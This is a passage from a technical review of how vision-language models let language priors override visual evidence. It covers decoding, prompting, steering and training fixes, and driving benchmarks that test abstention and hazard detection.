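On both test sets, contrastive decoding made the model say "yes" more often about objects that were present and also about absent ones, which is the error it was meant to prevent. The model had mostly answered "no" for distorted images, so subtracting its scores for those images favoured "yes". Accuracy rose on the first set, where the model had said "yes" too rarely, and fell on the second.

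Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, tested whether contrastive decoding distinguishes wrong answers from right ones. They took 3,710 questions to which LLaVA-1.5 had answered "yes", 257 of them wrongly, and measured how far the method moved each answer. A useful correction would push the wrong answers towards "no" more strongly than the right ones. In random pairs of one wrong and one right answer, the method did so 52% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. It moved 96.5% of the wrong answers further towards "yes". A variant that keeps only the least important visual tokens raised the pairwise figure to 69%, but on average it also pushed wrong answers towards "yes".

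Adding the same constant to every "yes" score uses no information about any image. The best constant still gave 86.9% accuracy, higher than ordinary decoding (85.5%) and all three contrastive methods tested.

In captions, most of the reported improvement came from the rule that discards unlikely tokens. Leng and colleagues compared their method with random sampling, which sometimes picks an unlikely token. In Bendre and colleagues' test, 57.4% of LLaVA's captions mentioned an absent object with random sampling, 57.2% with contrastive decoding, and 50.0% when the model always chose the most likely token. That last method also did best in two newer models.

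The analysis of individual "yes" answers covers one old model, so a better distortion might still work on other models. But *First Logit Boosting* (2026) points out that the method runs the model twice for every token, and *ClearSight* (2025) reports that subtracting the prior can make the text less coherent.

### Worked examples in the prompt

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, put up to 32 solved examples before each question. Before asking about a three-legged peacock, for instance, they might show a five-legged dog with the answer "5" and a two-legged parrot with the answer "2". The model's weights stay the same, so if the examples correct its answer, it could probably already count the legs.

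The examples covered the possible answers evenly and mixed ordinary pictures with altered ones, so that copying the most common answer would not help. The questions were about leg counts, colours, shapes, directions and spatial relations. With 16 examples, the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL gained 27.2 points on altered pictures and 2.9 on ordinary ones. The 32-billion-parameter version gained 15.1 points on altered pictures and lost 1.6 on ordinary ones.

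This is an improvement in telling altered pictures from ordinary ones, because a model that had only learned to avoid the usual answer would have done much worse on ordinary pictures. Leg counting did show a little of that effect, as the 32-billion-parameter model gained 32.6 points on altered animals but lost 7.0 on ordinary ones.

#### Blocking the peacock

Wang and colleagues then estimated which visual tokens represented cues tied to the prior, such as "peacock", and which represented evidence for the right answer, such as "leg". In all four models they examined, 16 examples reduced the attention per token on the first group and increased it on the second. To test whether these tokens affected the answers, they blocked some of them. These are the accuracies for the 32-billion Qwen3-VL on ordinary and altered pictures together:

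| Condition | Legs | Colour | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 32.1% | 80.3% | 86.4% |
| No examples, random tokens blocked | 28.2% | 83.8% | 79.2% |
| No examples, prior-linked tokens blocked | 46.3% | 95.3% | 92.6% |
| 16 examples | 54.4% | 92.2% | 94.5% |
| 16 examples with blank pictures | 28.4% | 76.2% | 81.5% |
| 16 examples, evidence tokens blocked | 24.3% | 68.2% | 73.8% |

Blocking the prior-linked tokens helped much more than blocking the same number of random ones, so the prior-linked tokens were causing some of the errors. Blocking them also lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by up to 4.7 points. The blank pictures show that a longer prompt with a familiar answer format doesn't produce the gain. The last row is weaker evidence, since hiding the legs would hurt any model that counts them.

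Sixteen examples of counting plain circles, with no animals, raised leg-counting accuracy from 32.1% to 43.5%, about half of the full gain. This suggests that the altered examples did more than teach the model to expect strange animals.

Examples can't supply a skill that the model lacks. They gave no consistent benefit when models had to count between 8 and 16 plain shapes. The examples also have to fit the task. Examples about the shapes of traffic signs lowered leg-counting accuracy to 25.2%. Small models sometimes got much worse with examples. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 fell from 64% to 22% on object direction, possibly because 16 or 32 examples with pictures can take more than 100,000 tokens.

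### Editing internal vectors

Steering changes a model's internal vectors while it is answering. Gong and colleagues tried steering on their screenshots, where a sentence naming an outdated location could override what the screen showed. They recorded the vectors at the last input position once with that sentence and once with an irrelevant one. The difference between the two recordings is the change the outdated sentence causes.

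They collected many such differences and extracted the directions along which the change varied most, which they call Prior Directions. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, 32 of these directions accounted for 50% to 64% of the squared size of the change on new screenshots. As a control, they shuffled the recordings so that each difference combined two unrelated screenshots. Directions extracted from the shuffled recordings accounted for 38% to 51%.

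They then used 16 directions to edit the vectors in the later layers:

edited vector = vector with the outdated sentence − 0.25 × the part of the change that lies along the directions

They tried this on 66 questions, spread over four models, that the models answered correctly after the irrelevant sentence and wrongly after the outdated one:

| What the edit removed | Right answers restored |
|---|---|
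| Change along the matched directions | 60 of 66 |
| Change along the directions from shuffled recordings | 59 of 66 |
| Only the part of the shuffled edit that lies along the matched directions | 59 of 66 |
| Only the rest of the shuffled edit | 20 of 66 |
| A random direction | 7 of 66 |

Gong and colleagues scaled the last three edits to the same size as the first. The matched directions described the prior's effect clearly better than the shuffled ones, but corrected almost the same number of answers, because the two edits had largely the same direction on these questions. Finding a direction linked to a prior therefore doesn't show that a change along it will correct the model's behaviour, or do so better than a change along another direction.

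The edit can help diagnose the problem but isn't yet a practical fix. It needs the vector from the same question without the outdated sentence, and anyone who has that vector could use the model's answer to that version instead. All 66 cases were failures, so the test couldn't measure how many correct answers the edit would spoil. The prior also came from a sentence in the prompt, so the result may not extend to priors the model learned in training.

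### Preference learning on pairs of images

In direct preference optimization, or DPO, a model learns from a preferred and a rejected answer. The method compares the model with a frozen copy of itself:

r(answer | image) = log p(answer | image, question) in the trained model − the same quantity in the frozen copy

The loss falls as r for the preferred answer rises above r for the rejected one. If both answers concern the same image, the model can often lower the loss without using the image. For example, when most rejected answers name absent objects, answering "no" more often is enough.

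Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?*, designed Pair-DPO to close this loophole by comparing one answer across two images. For a green and a yellow banana, the loss would be

½ log(1 + e^(−β[r(green | green banana) − r(green | yellow banana)])) + ½ log(1 + e^(−β[r(yellow | yellow banana) − r(yellow | green banana)])),

where β sets how sharply the loss responds. Suppose training makes "green" likelier by the same factor for every banana. Both values of r for "green" rise equally, their difference stays the same, and the loss doesn't fall. A general shift towards "no" cancels in the same way.

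Zhang and colleagues used pairs of microscope slides of tumours. The slides in each pair came from different patients with the same cancer type and hospital, but their pathology reports gave opposite findings, such as dead tissue being present or absent. Among the pairs where the model changed its answer between slides, the change was in the right direction 65.5% of the time after Pair-DPO training, compared with 60.5% after equally long ordinary training. Chance is 50%, and the two confidence intervals overlap.

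The trained model still depended heavily on its priors. On questions that general models had failed to answer without the slides, it scored 67.4% with the slides and 57.8% without them. Its answer probabilities for two opposite slides differed by an average of 0.108, on a scale where 2 is a complete reversal. Some of this dependence is unavoidable, because a report describes the whole specimen and a slide shows one section of it.

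Training on real pairs worked better than an older method that creates the second image by removing the relevant pieces of a slide. After training only on these edited pairs, the difference in answer probabilities was 0.067, compared with 0.190 for real pairs. Zhang and colleagues think the model learned to detect that pieces had been removed.

They also trained eight general models on pairs of ordinary images. The share of question groups answered entirely correctly rose by 6.3 to 13.9 points over the untrained models. But accuracy on single questions was only 0.2 to 1.7 points higher than with ordinary training on the same pairs, so the choice of data probably mattered more than the new loss. *Decoupling Contrastive Decoding* gives examples where a model trained with ordinary DPO wrongly answers general questions that it had answered correctly before training, and in one case slips into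 Japanese. These individual examples don't show how often this happens.

### Reinforcement learning and rewards for perception

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to each question, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The score usually depends on the final answer, so a model can score well by relying on language priors, as *Beyond Where to Look* (2026) points out.

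*Same Reward, Different Skills* measured how much models improve when every training image is replaced with a grey canvas. On geometry problems tested with real images, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 23.8 points from training with real images and 12.5 points from training with grey canvases. For a 7-billion-parameter model, training with grey canvases gave 78% of the gain from training with real images. In longer training with real images, the smaller model's benchmark accuracy rose from 17.5% to about 44%, while its pair accuracy at locating a named point in a plot fell from 45.5% to about 41%.

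Singla and colleagues trained a small Qwen model by rewarding correct answers. It improved on every version of their questions, and part of the gain carried over to new sources. They call reliance on textual priors "partially trainable". Given the grey-canvas results, such a gain may not all come from the images.

Some training methods reward perception. *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) introduced PAPO, which hides part of the image, such as 60% of its patches, and rewards the model when its output probabilities change. This encourages the model to depend on the image, but it rewards changes in the wrong direction equally. *Are We Rewarding the Wrong Module?* (2026) checks perception with lists of questions about what each image shows. Its own training method produced 7,084 correct answers, only 175 more than PAPO. Even correct observations may not help,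 because a reward for perception doesn't control how the model uses them in its later reasoning, according to *Beyond Where to Look*.

The other approach is to keep the ordinary reward but train on questions that a model can't answer without looking at the image, as with the altered video clips used for speed. *Same Reward, Different Skills* used questions about plots of labelled points, such as what the x-coordinate of the lowest point is. Each plot had a second version with one fact changed, such as that point's position. After 100 training steps, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on more crowded plots had risen from 42.5% to 87.5%. Training with grey canvases produced essentially none of this gain. Adding captions that gave away the answers during training reduced the gain after 30 steps from 32.3 to 12.0 points, although the model earned about the same reward.

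Favouring one answer can't explain this improvement. On a separate set of matched plots, pair accuracy at locating named points rose from 76.8% to 94.8%. The encoder and connector stayed frozen, so the language model had learned to use visual tokens it was already receiving.

Thirty steps of training only on plots lowered accuracy on ordinary visual questions from 50.9% to 41.9%. With a mixture of one third plots and two thirds ordinary questions, accuracy was 51.9%, and the model kept more than 80% of the gain on plots. Training on ordinary questions alone reached 54.8%, about three points higher than the mixture. The new skill transferred little to other kinds of plot or to tables, where accuracy at reading marked values changed by at most 5.3 points. The experiments did not extend the training to photographs.

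## Driving models that answer when the camera shows little or nothing

Methods for making a model use its image assume that the image contains the answer. On the road it may not, because rain can smear a lens, a camera can drop out, or a lorry can hide a cyclist. The model should then abstain, which means declining to answer because the available evidence doesn't settle the question. Developers value vision-language models in cars partly because these models can explain a driving decision in words, but an explanation gives no information about the road if the model would write the same one with the cameras off.

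### DriveBench: damaged images and black ones

Papers on later driving tests often refer to DriveBench, which Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* DriveBench uses 1,261 questions about 200 moments from nuScenes, a public collection of recordings from cars with several cameras. The multiple-choice perception questions ask how a particular object is moving. Behaviour questions ask how the car carrying the cameras will steer and how fast it will go. Prediction and planning questions require free-text answers.

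A program then damaged the images in 15 ways, including fog, darkness, water on the lens, motion blur, lost frames and compression errors. Twelve models, all now old, answered the questions. They included GPT-4o, several open models and two trained for driving.

The damage hurt people more than it hurt most models. On behaviour questions, the average human score fell from 69.5 to 54.1 out of 100, while GPT-4o's went from 45.4 to 44.3. A steady score could mean that a model sees well through fog, or that it never relied on the view. To tell these apart, Xie and colleagues replaced the images with black ones. They report accuracy for the models that beat random guessing on clear images:

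| | Perception, clear | Perception, black | Behaviour, clear | Behaviour, black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 33% | 33% | 25% | 25% |
| People | 93.3% | – | 69.5% | – |
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% | 25.5% | 24.0% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% | 36.5% | 40.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 50.0% | 50.0% | 32.5% | 33.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 59.0% | 56.5% | 30.0% | 23.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% | 33.5% | 24.0% |
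| Qwen2-VL-72B | 60.0% | 23.5% | 23.0% | 36.5% |
| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 17.5% | 26.5% | 30.0% |

Perception accuracy changed by at most three points for four of the seven models when they could see nothing. GPT-4o's half-point gain amounts to one question out of about 200. The other three models lost between 20 and 37 points, so the failure was not universal. The behaviour columns are less informative because most models scored close to chance even with clear images.

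On perception, Phi-3 and Qwen2-VL-72B scored well below the 33% expected from random choice among three options, so they may often have declined to choose. Declining is the right response to a black image, but it counts as an error in the accuracy score.

Xie and colleagues removed many questions that needed several frames, and favoured ones that GPT-4o could interpret correctly from a single frame. This selection probably helped GPT-4o in the comparison with other models. It may also have kept questions that GPT-4o got right from the wording, since a correct answer doesn't show whether the model used the frame.

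### What the questions gave away

A perception question identifies its object by camera and position, for example a point in the rear camera's picture that is 70% of the way across and 62% of the way down. These details make the language prior informative, because they hint at the answer even without the image. A vehicle in the middle of the front camera's view is probably in the same lane and going straight ahead, while one near the edge is more likely to be turning or crossing. Xie and colleagues mapped Qwen2-VL-7B's answers by camera and position when it was shown black images, and concluded that the model could use these details to guess.

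In several errors that Xie and colleagues examined, GPT-4o had clear images but still judged which way a pedestrian or car was moving by its position in the frame rather than the direction it faced.

A model can also take a shortcut by guessing the most common answer. In the dataset from which DriveBench drew its questions, "going straight" was the answer to 78.6% of questions about the car's own movement, although DriveBench rebalanced them.

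### How the scoring rewarded fluent invention

GPT-3.5 graded the free-text answers out of 100. On planning questions, GPT-4o averaged 75.8 with clear images and 73.2 with black ones. Dolphins, a model trained for driving, scored higher without visual information than with it (61.0 versus 52.9 on planning and 40.0 versus 32.7 on prediction).

The judge received only text, so it could not distinguish an invented fire hydrant from a real one unless the reference answer mentioned it. Its marking scheme also gave points for clarity, grammar and suitability to driving as well as for correctness. In one example with lost frames, LLaVA-NeXT listed objects that the remaining images didn't show and scored 58, while GPT-4o mentioned only visible objects and scored 60.

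The judge scored more strictly when it had more context. One answer scored 86 when the judge had only the marking scheme and the reference answer, 65 when it also had the question, and 60 when a description of the object was added.

Some of the planning questions also need little vision. One asks which actions could lead to a collision with a given object, and sudden acceleration is a reasonable answer on almost any street. A model can score well on such a question with a black image without inventing anything, so the question can't test whether it uses the image.

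*Robust Driving QA through Metadata-Grounded Context and Task-Specific Prompts* (Yu, Park et al., 2025) describes an entry in a competition with similar questions and reports that longer answers received higher scores. The system's accuracy on multiple-choice perception questions about damaged images rose from 68% to 97%. But the prompt included the dataset's annotations, which stated whether each nearby vehicle was moving or stopped, so this result doesn't show that the model could interpret the damaged images. A car whose camera has just failed would have no human annotations to use.

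### Acknowledging damage when the prompt names it

Models rarely mentioned the corruption unless the question did. Xie and colleagues rewrote questions to name it, for example by referring to a snowy day. GPT-4o's accuracy then fell for 14 of the 15 corruptions, by up to 14 points, and LLaVA-NeXT's fell by about 20 points on average. The models expressed more uncertainty, and in some responses they said they couldn't determine an object's movement because the camera had crashed. Much of the fall in accuracy may therefore reflect models appropriately acknowledging uncertainty.

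Models probably fail to mention camera problems because an ordinary driving question calls for an answer and an explanation, which makes a remark about the camera an improbable continuation. Mentioning a camera crash in the question makes such a remark much more probable, but the model's caution could then come from the wording alone. A useful control would be to name a corruption that the image doesn't have, since a model that responds to the image should then answer as usual.

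Asking models directly what was wrong with an image gives better evidence that they could detect the damage. LLaVA-1.5-13B identified the type of motion blur in 80% of cases and the weather condition in 62%. Yet mentioning the damage in the driving question hardly changed the model's accuracy. It answered "going ahead" whatever the damage, so its driving answers didn't depend on the image.

Damage to an image can also change a model's answer without the model mentioning the damage. GPT-4o tended to report that the car was driving fast when the images had synthetic motion blur. Real blur would be some evidence of speed, so the inference was reasonable even though the blur was misleading. It also shows that GPT-4o was using the images at least to some extent.

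### DriveAnswer: withholding only the decisive part

A completely black image is easy to detect and probably rare on the road. More often, the cameras show most of the scene but not the part needed to answer the question. *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das, 2026) introduces DriveAnswer, a test of this case with 20,151 questions about 802 nuScenes scenes. Each question comes in two versions. The strong version includes every camera view and moment needed to answer. The weak version withholds at least one of them, so the correct response is to abstain.

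The images are the original recordings with no added damage, and in 60% of the weak versions every object in the question is still visible. For instance, a single frame can clearly show a pedestrian but not whether she is walking or standing still. A human reviewer checked 120 questions and agreed that the evidence was sufficient in 117 of the strong versions and insufficient in 117 of the weak ones.

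The main measure is pair success:

pair success = 1 if the answer to the strong version is correct and the answer to the weak version is "abstain", and 0 otherwise.

Always answering gives a score of zero, and so does always abstaining. Five open models took the main test of 2,830 questions without any special training:

| Model | Correct with enough evidence | Abstained despite enough evidence | Answered without enough evidence | Pair success |
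|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 67.31% | 6.54% | 30.42% | 44.35% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 54.81% | 11.77% | 50.74% | 17.42% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 55.44% | 13.18% | 55.94% | 13.71% |
| Molmo2-ER | 53.64% | 17.39% | 58.98% | 14.13% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 39.47% | 6.64% | 70.64% | 8.62% |

If Qwen3-VL-8B's successes on the two versions were unrelated, it would have got both right in about 27% of pairs (0.548 × 0.493). It managed 17%, so the questions it could answer tended to be ones it also answered without enough evidence. The results for each kind of question help to explain this:

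| Kind of question | Test questions | Gemma-4-12B, strong version | Gemma-4-12B, pairs | Qwen3-VL-8B, strong version | Qwen3-VL-8B, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is an object moving or stationary? | 1,109 | 76% | 34% | 83% | 1% |
| Where is one object relative to another? | 868 | 70% | 51% | 31% | 27% |
| How does that relation change over time? | 438 | 49% | 46% | 34% | 16% |
| Can another camera identify the object? | 201 | 55% | 54% | 52% | 52% |
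| Where is an object relative to a lane or crossing? | 185 | 55% | 52% | 43% | 26% |
| Can a nearby moment identify the object? | 29 | 97% | 93% | 83% | 83% |

Whether Qwen3-VL-8B abstained depended more on the kind of question than on the evidence. On motion questions, it answered 83.23% of the strong versions correctly but got only 1.08% of the pairs right, because it also answered 98% of the weak versions. On questions about whether another camera could identify an object, it abstained on every weak version and on 48% of the strong ones.

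DriveAnswer's scoring is strict about motion. It counts any answer to a weak version as unsupported, even a reasonable guess that turns out to be right. For example, a car in a marked parking bay is probably stationary, and a single frame can justify saying so with some confidence. A test that accepted probabilities could distinguish a cautious "probably parked" from an unfounded claim. But a model that commits to an answer in 98% of cases is not separating the frames that support a reasonable guess from those that don't.

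Finding the right objects didn't solve the problem either. In separate requests, Nguyen and colleagues asked the models to draw a box around every object a question depended on. Qwen3-VL-8B located all of them for 52% of the motion questions, so it often found the objects but lacked evidence of their movement. Gemma-4-12B achieved pair success and also boxed every object correctly on 21.55% of all questions.

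Gemma-4-12B abstained 69% of the time when only the decisive part was missing, and much more often when there were no images at all. On a slightly larger version of the test with every image removed, it abstained on 96% of the strong versions and over 99% of the weak ones. Nguyen and colleagues take the result without images as a sign that the wording and camera labels don't give the answers away. This is weak evidence, because a model that abstains isn't trying to guess. A version of the test that required an answer would show how often the model could get it right from the wording alone.

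### Training a model to abstain

Nguyen and colleagues then trained small sets of added weights in Gemma-4-12B and Qwen3-VL-8B on 13,215 of these questions. Both versions of a question contributed to the loss:

loss = ½ [−log p(correct answer | strong version) − log p(abstain | weak version)]

As with the altered video clips, a model that ignores the difference between the versions can do no better than an even split, which gives a loss of 0.69.

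| Model | Answered without enough evidence | Abstained despite enough evidence | Pair success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B, before | 30.42% | 6.54% | 44.35% |
| Gemma-4-12B, after | 0.42% | 2.76% | 81.20% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, before | 50.74% | 11.77% | 17.42% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, after | 1.70% | 1.66% | 82.86% |

Unsupported answers and unnecessary abstentions both fell, so the models had learned to distinguish the two versions. If they had only become more cautious, unnecessary abstentions would have risen. Adding training on the boxes barely changed the answers, but the share of questions on which Gemma-4-12B had both pair success and all boxes correct rose from 43% to 62%. A further loss term that directly compared the two versions made little difference.

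It is less clear what the models learned to detect. The weak version of a motion question keeps one main frame and removes the evidence from other moments, and the weak version of a question about a second camera omits that camera's view. A model could therefore learn to abstain whenever it receives fewer images than usual. After training, Qwen3-VL-8B got both versions right on all 201 questions about whether another camera could identify an object, yet it located every required object for only 1% of them. It had not been trained on bounding boxes at that stage, so the low figure doesn't prove that it ignored the images. Still, we would expect a model that counts images to answer perfectly while rarely locating the evidence.

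A simple check would be to remove an irrelevant view from the strong version or add one to the weak version. The answer should change only if the model relies on the number of images rather than the evidence in them.

A seventh kind of question, outside the main test, asks whether the car should proceed, slow or stop. Before training, four of the five models answered every weak version instead of abstaining. After separate training that included these questions, Gemma-4-12B got 63% to 66% of the pairs right and Qwen3-VL-8B about 76%. However, "slow" was the correct action in 124 of the 161 test questions, so a model that answered "slow" to every strong version and abstained on every weak one would score 77% without considering the traffic.

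The test scenes were new to the trained models but came from the same dataset, with the same cameras and question templates. Nguyen and colleagues didn't blur or otherwise degrade the recordings, so the training didn't specifically teach the models to abstain when a lens is smeared or a camera goes dark. Half of the training examples called for abstention, but the share could be much higher or lower in actual use. The large gains are good evidence that models can learn to recognise particular gaps in nuScenes recordings, but weak evidence that the same models would notice an unfamiliar gap in another car's recordings.

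The training did not fix misreadings either, so a low rate of unsupported answers doesn't mean the remaining answers are accurate. Even when Gemma-4-12B had enough evidence to place an object relative to a lane or crossing, it was right only 51% of the time and wrong about 39% of the time.

### Blurred signs and local traffic rules

Another test covers six countries and includes recordings from other datasets. Ma, Xiao and Jiang (2026), in *GEODRIVE-BENCH*, collected 5,053 multiple-choice questions whose answers depend on local traffic rules, such as whether a driver may turn on a red light. The model has to work out the country from the picture. These are the accuracies when models answered directly, without writing out their reasoning:

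| Model | Original image | Blurred image | No image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-12B | 60.1% | 56.9% | 45.5% |
| InternVL3-8B | 61.0% | 58.9% | 48.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 58.8% | 57.0% | 47.2% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 42.2% | 43.1% | 40.5% |

The three stronger models lost 11 to 17 points when they had no image, with or without written reasoning. When the images were blurred, they lost only 1 to 4 points, apart from a negligible gain for Qwen3-VL-8B with written reasoning. When LLaVA-1.6-7B answered without written reasoning, it got about the same number of answers right in every condition, which suggests it hardly used the images.

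The blind scores are well above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Ma and colleagues attribute part of this to cautious answers such as slowing down or yielding, which are often right. They told the models in the prompt that no image was available. In Asadi and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.1 scored lower with such a notice than without one, so the models Ma and colleagues tested might score even higher blind without it.

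The image was less necessary when the prompt included the relevant traffic rule. InternVL3-8B scored 65.5% with the rule but no image, which was higher than its score with the image but no rule.

Ma and colleagues conclude that the models use the general layout of a scene but rarely its fine details, because blur lowered their scores only slightly. That fits the results, but the blur may also have been too mild to hide the signs. Testing people on the blurred images would help, as it did in DriveBench, where human scores showed that the corruptions removed information people needed. If the models weren't reading the signs on clear images, their stability under blur doesn't show that they are robust.

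### From answering questions to steering a car

All three tests ask questions about recorded scenes, so the model's answers don't affect the next image. In closed-loop driving, each command changes what the camera records next. The system can correct a small error using later images, or a series of small errors can put the car off the road. Question-answering scores therefore don't directly measure driving ability. The language model also may not control the car directly. *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) describes some systems in which it only adjusts the settings of a conventional driving program or proposes a rough path for one to refine.

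The question-answering results also come from old or fairly small models, since Ma and colleagues left out proprietary models and the largest model in DriveAnswer has 12 billion parameters. Ramabadran and colleagues tested frontier models in closed-loop driving. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol each drove a real Toyota Corolla through a 127-metre course of cones in a car park, with a human ready to brake. The models requested camera frames and sent commands for steering, speed and duration. GPT-6 Astra finished the course on its second attempt. The other three models covered 45%, 11% and 6% of the course on their best attempts.

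Some failures resembled those in the question-answering tests. GPT-5.6 Sol described the car as "centered between the near green-left and red-right cones" and then drove over the line of cones. The frame showed the cones clearly, but the model's commentary relied on a convention that colour marks the side of the lane, which didn't apply to this course. The model wrote afterwards, "The decisive error was assuming that cone color identified boundary side."

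The models also acted on old evidence. The car could keep moving while a model worked out its next command, and with GPT-6 Astra it typically travelled about four metres between the model's last frame and the start of the next command. On its best attempt, Claude Fable 5.1 sent its last command 20 seconds after its last frame, and the turn was too gentle to keep the car on the course. Each frame came with its age, so the models had the information to recognise that it was out of date. On its successful attempt, GPT-6 Astra drove more slowly and requested 33 frames, compared with 13 on its first.

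Each model had only one trial of up to three attempts, and the later attempts could draw on the earlier ones. Slow responses and the car's limited steering also contributed to the failures, so we can't tell from the results how many came from expectations overriding the image. Ramabadran and colleagues also didn't black out the camera to test whether a model that can finish the course would stop when it could no longer see. Their controller limited the danger by ending every command after at most 60 seconds and then braking the car, whether or not the model had recognised that it needed another look.

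## Why answers from priors fail most on rare and hazardous events

GPT-5.6 Sol treated a cone's colour as marking the side of the lane, which would have been right on most courses. Assumptions drawn from experience are usually right, but the exceptions include many of the events that a driver or a site supervisor most needs to know about.

### When relying on a base rate is the right choice

Suppose that one in 1,000 frames from a car's camera shows an obstacle in the road, so the prior odds of an obstacle are 1 to 999. At dusk, a dark patch appears in 90% of the frames with an obstacle and, because of shadows, in 9% of those without one. Seeing the patch therefore multiplies the odds of an obstacle by 10.

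A model that ignored the base rate would report an obstacle whenever it saw a patch. In 10,000 frames, it would make about 899 false reports and miss one of the ten obstacles. A model that used the base rate would put the probability of an obstacle at about 1% when it saw a patch, so it would answer "clear" every time and make only ten errors, all of them missed obstacles.

With evidence this weak, relying on the prior removes almost 99% of the errors. But all ten of the remaining errors are missed obstacles.

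### Discounting strong evidence

In daylight, the image might be 20,000 times more likely with an obstacle than without one. Bayes' rule then gives odds of 20,000 to 999 that an obstacle is present, a probability of about 95%. Evidence this strong overcomes even a very low prior if the model gives it full weight.

In the cue-combination formula from Barua and colleagues, the weight multiplies the logarithm of the evidence. A weight of 0.5 therefore reduces 20,000 to its square root, about 141, and the probability of an obstacle falls to 12%:

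| Weight on visual evidence | Probability if prior odds are 1 to 999 | Probability if prior odds are even |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 0.7 | 51% | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 99.3% |

These weights are invented. Barua and colleagues fitted their weights on pictures paired with contradictory passages, so those weights don't measure how much a model would discount a rare obstacle.

When the prior odds are even, underweighting the evidence barely changes the probability and never changes the answer. For the rare obstacle, it changes both. At full weight, the evidence must favor the obstacle by 999 to 1 to make it as likely as not, but at half weight it must favor the obstacle by about a million to 1. A test made up mainly of events the model already expects could miss this weakness entirely.

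### What an average score hides

A model that always answered "going straight" would score 78.6% on the questions about the car's own movement in DriveBench's source data, but it would miss every turn. Xie and colleagues warn that training on such data encourages a model to memorise the most common answer. They also report that always answering "going ahead" can score above 90% on some questions about motion. The prior does not explain every missed turn, because sometimes the only sign of a turn is a faint indicator light or a change over several frames.

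Al Maruf, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *BD-HazardVLM*, tested three small open models on 500 road scenes from Bangladesh. They had chosen the scenes for their variety of hazards, so always answering "hazard" would have scored 89.0%. The models scored between 88.0% and 89.2%. Their results on severity were more revealing:

| Model | Severity correct | High-severity cases found, out of 58 |
|---|---|---|
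| InternVL3-8B | 61.2% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 58.8% | 3 |
| MiniCPM-V-4.6 | 49.8% | 13 |

The model with the best average found none of the 58 most serious cases, mostly because it answered "medium". MiniCPM found the most, partly because it answered "high" too often. The labels are unlikely to explain the score of zero, although only one person initially labelled each image and severity is partly a matter of opinion.

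Qwen2.5-VL also named rickshaws as the main hazard in 85.2% of the images, although they were the main hazard in 41.0%. Always choosing rickshaws would have been more accurate than all three models, the best of which identified the main hazard in 38.2% of images.

### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

Accuracy counts every error equally. Suppose instead that braking for nothing costs 1 unit and hitting an obstacle costs 500. For the 10,000 frames at dusk, the totals would be:

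| Model | False reports | Missed obstacles | Errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports every dark patch | 899 | 1 | 900 | 1,399 |
| Always answers "clear" | 0 | 10 | 10 | 5,000 |

The first model makes 90 times as many errors at little more than a quarter of the cost. If *p* is the probability of an obstacle, braking is the cheaper choice when

500 × *p* > 1 × (1 − *p*),

which means whenever *p* is above about 0.2%.

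The base rate is therefore still useful, because a driver can accept that a dark patch is 99% likely to be harmless and slow down anyway. The harm comes from reducing the estimate to "the road is clear". Even the model that discounted the daylight evidence put the probability of an obstacle at 12%. At that probability, driving on has an expected loss of 62 units, and braking has an expected loss of less than 1. If the model reports only the more likely answer, the system that controls the brakes doesn't receive the 12% estimate.

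### Obstacles inserted into real driving scenes

In *ReactBench-AD*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) inserted a pedestrian or a stationary car into recordings of real drives, at a point the recording vehicle was about to reach. They changed only the pixels of the object and its shadow. Four of the six models tested were vision-language-action models, which extend a vision-language model to output a path for the vehicle. The other two, DriveWAM and SimWAM, build on video generators.

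Each model planned a path with and without the object in view, and the researchers checked both paths against the object. The table shows how much more often the path was safe when the model could see the object, in percentage points, for objects two seconds ahead:

| Model | Crossing pedestrian | Standing pedestrian | Stationary car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 8.7 | 17.6 | 28.8 |
| Alpamayo 2 | 8.4 | 12.3 | 22.4 |
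| DriveWAM | 0.1 | 2.1 | 5.6 |
| AutoVLA | 0.9 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| SimWAM | 0.2 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| ReCogDrive | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.9 |

The Alpamayo models did better on recordings closer to their training data, but in the best case Alpamayo 1.5 still planned an unsafe path 62% of the time. Excluding cases where even hard braking would have been too late barely changed the gains.

The two Alpamayo models also write out their reasoning before planning. When a pedestrian stood in the way, the reasoning usually included the pedestrian and the need to slow or stop, but the planned path mostly didn't slow enough. In those cases, the failure came after accurate reasoning.

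With the stationary car, the report itself was often wrong or incomplete. Alpamayo 1.5 described the car as stationary in only 33% of cases and Alpamayo 2 in 24%. Alpamayo 1.5 most often wrote that it should keep its distance, which is what a driver does behind a moving car. Theodoridis and colleagues suspect that training biased the models towards treating cars ahead as moving. This fits a prior overriding the image, although the models may have failed to call the car stationary without describing it as moving.

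### Poor visibility, scarce training data or a prior?

Poor visibility doesn't explain these results, because a standard object detector found the inserted objects in 99.3% of the front-camera images. It could explain failures on other tests, such as those using COOOL, a collection of dashcam videos. According to *Vision and Language* (2026), the hazards in COOOL include animals, debris and smoke that may fill only a small part of the image.

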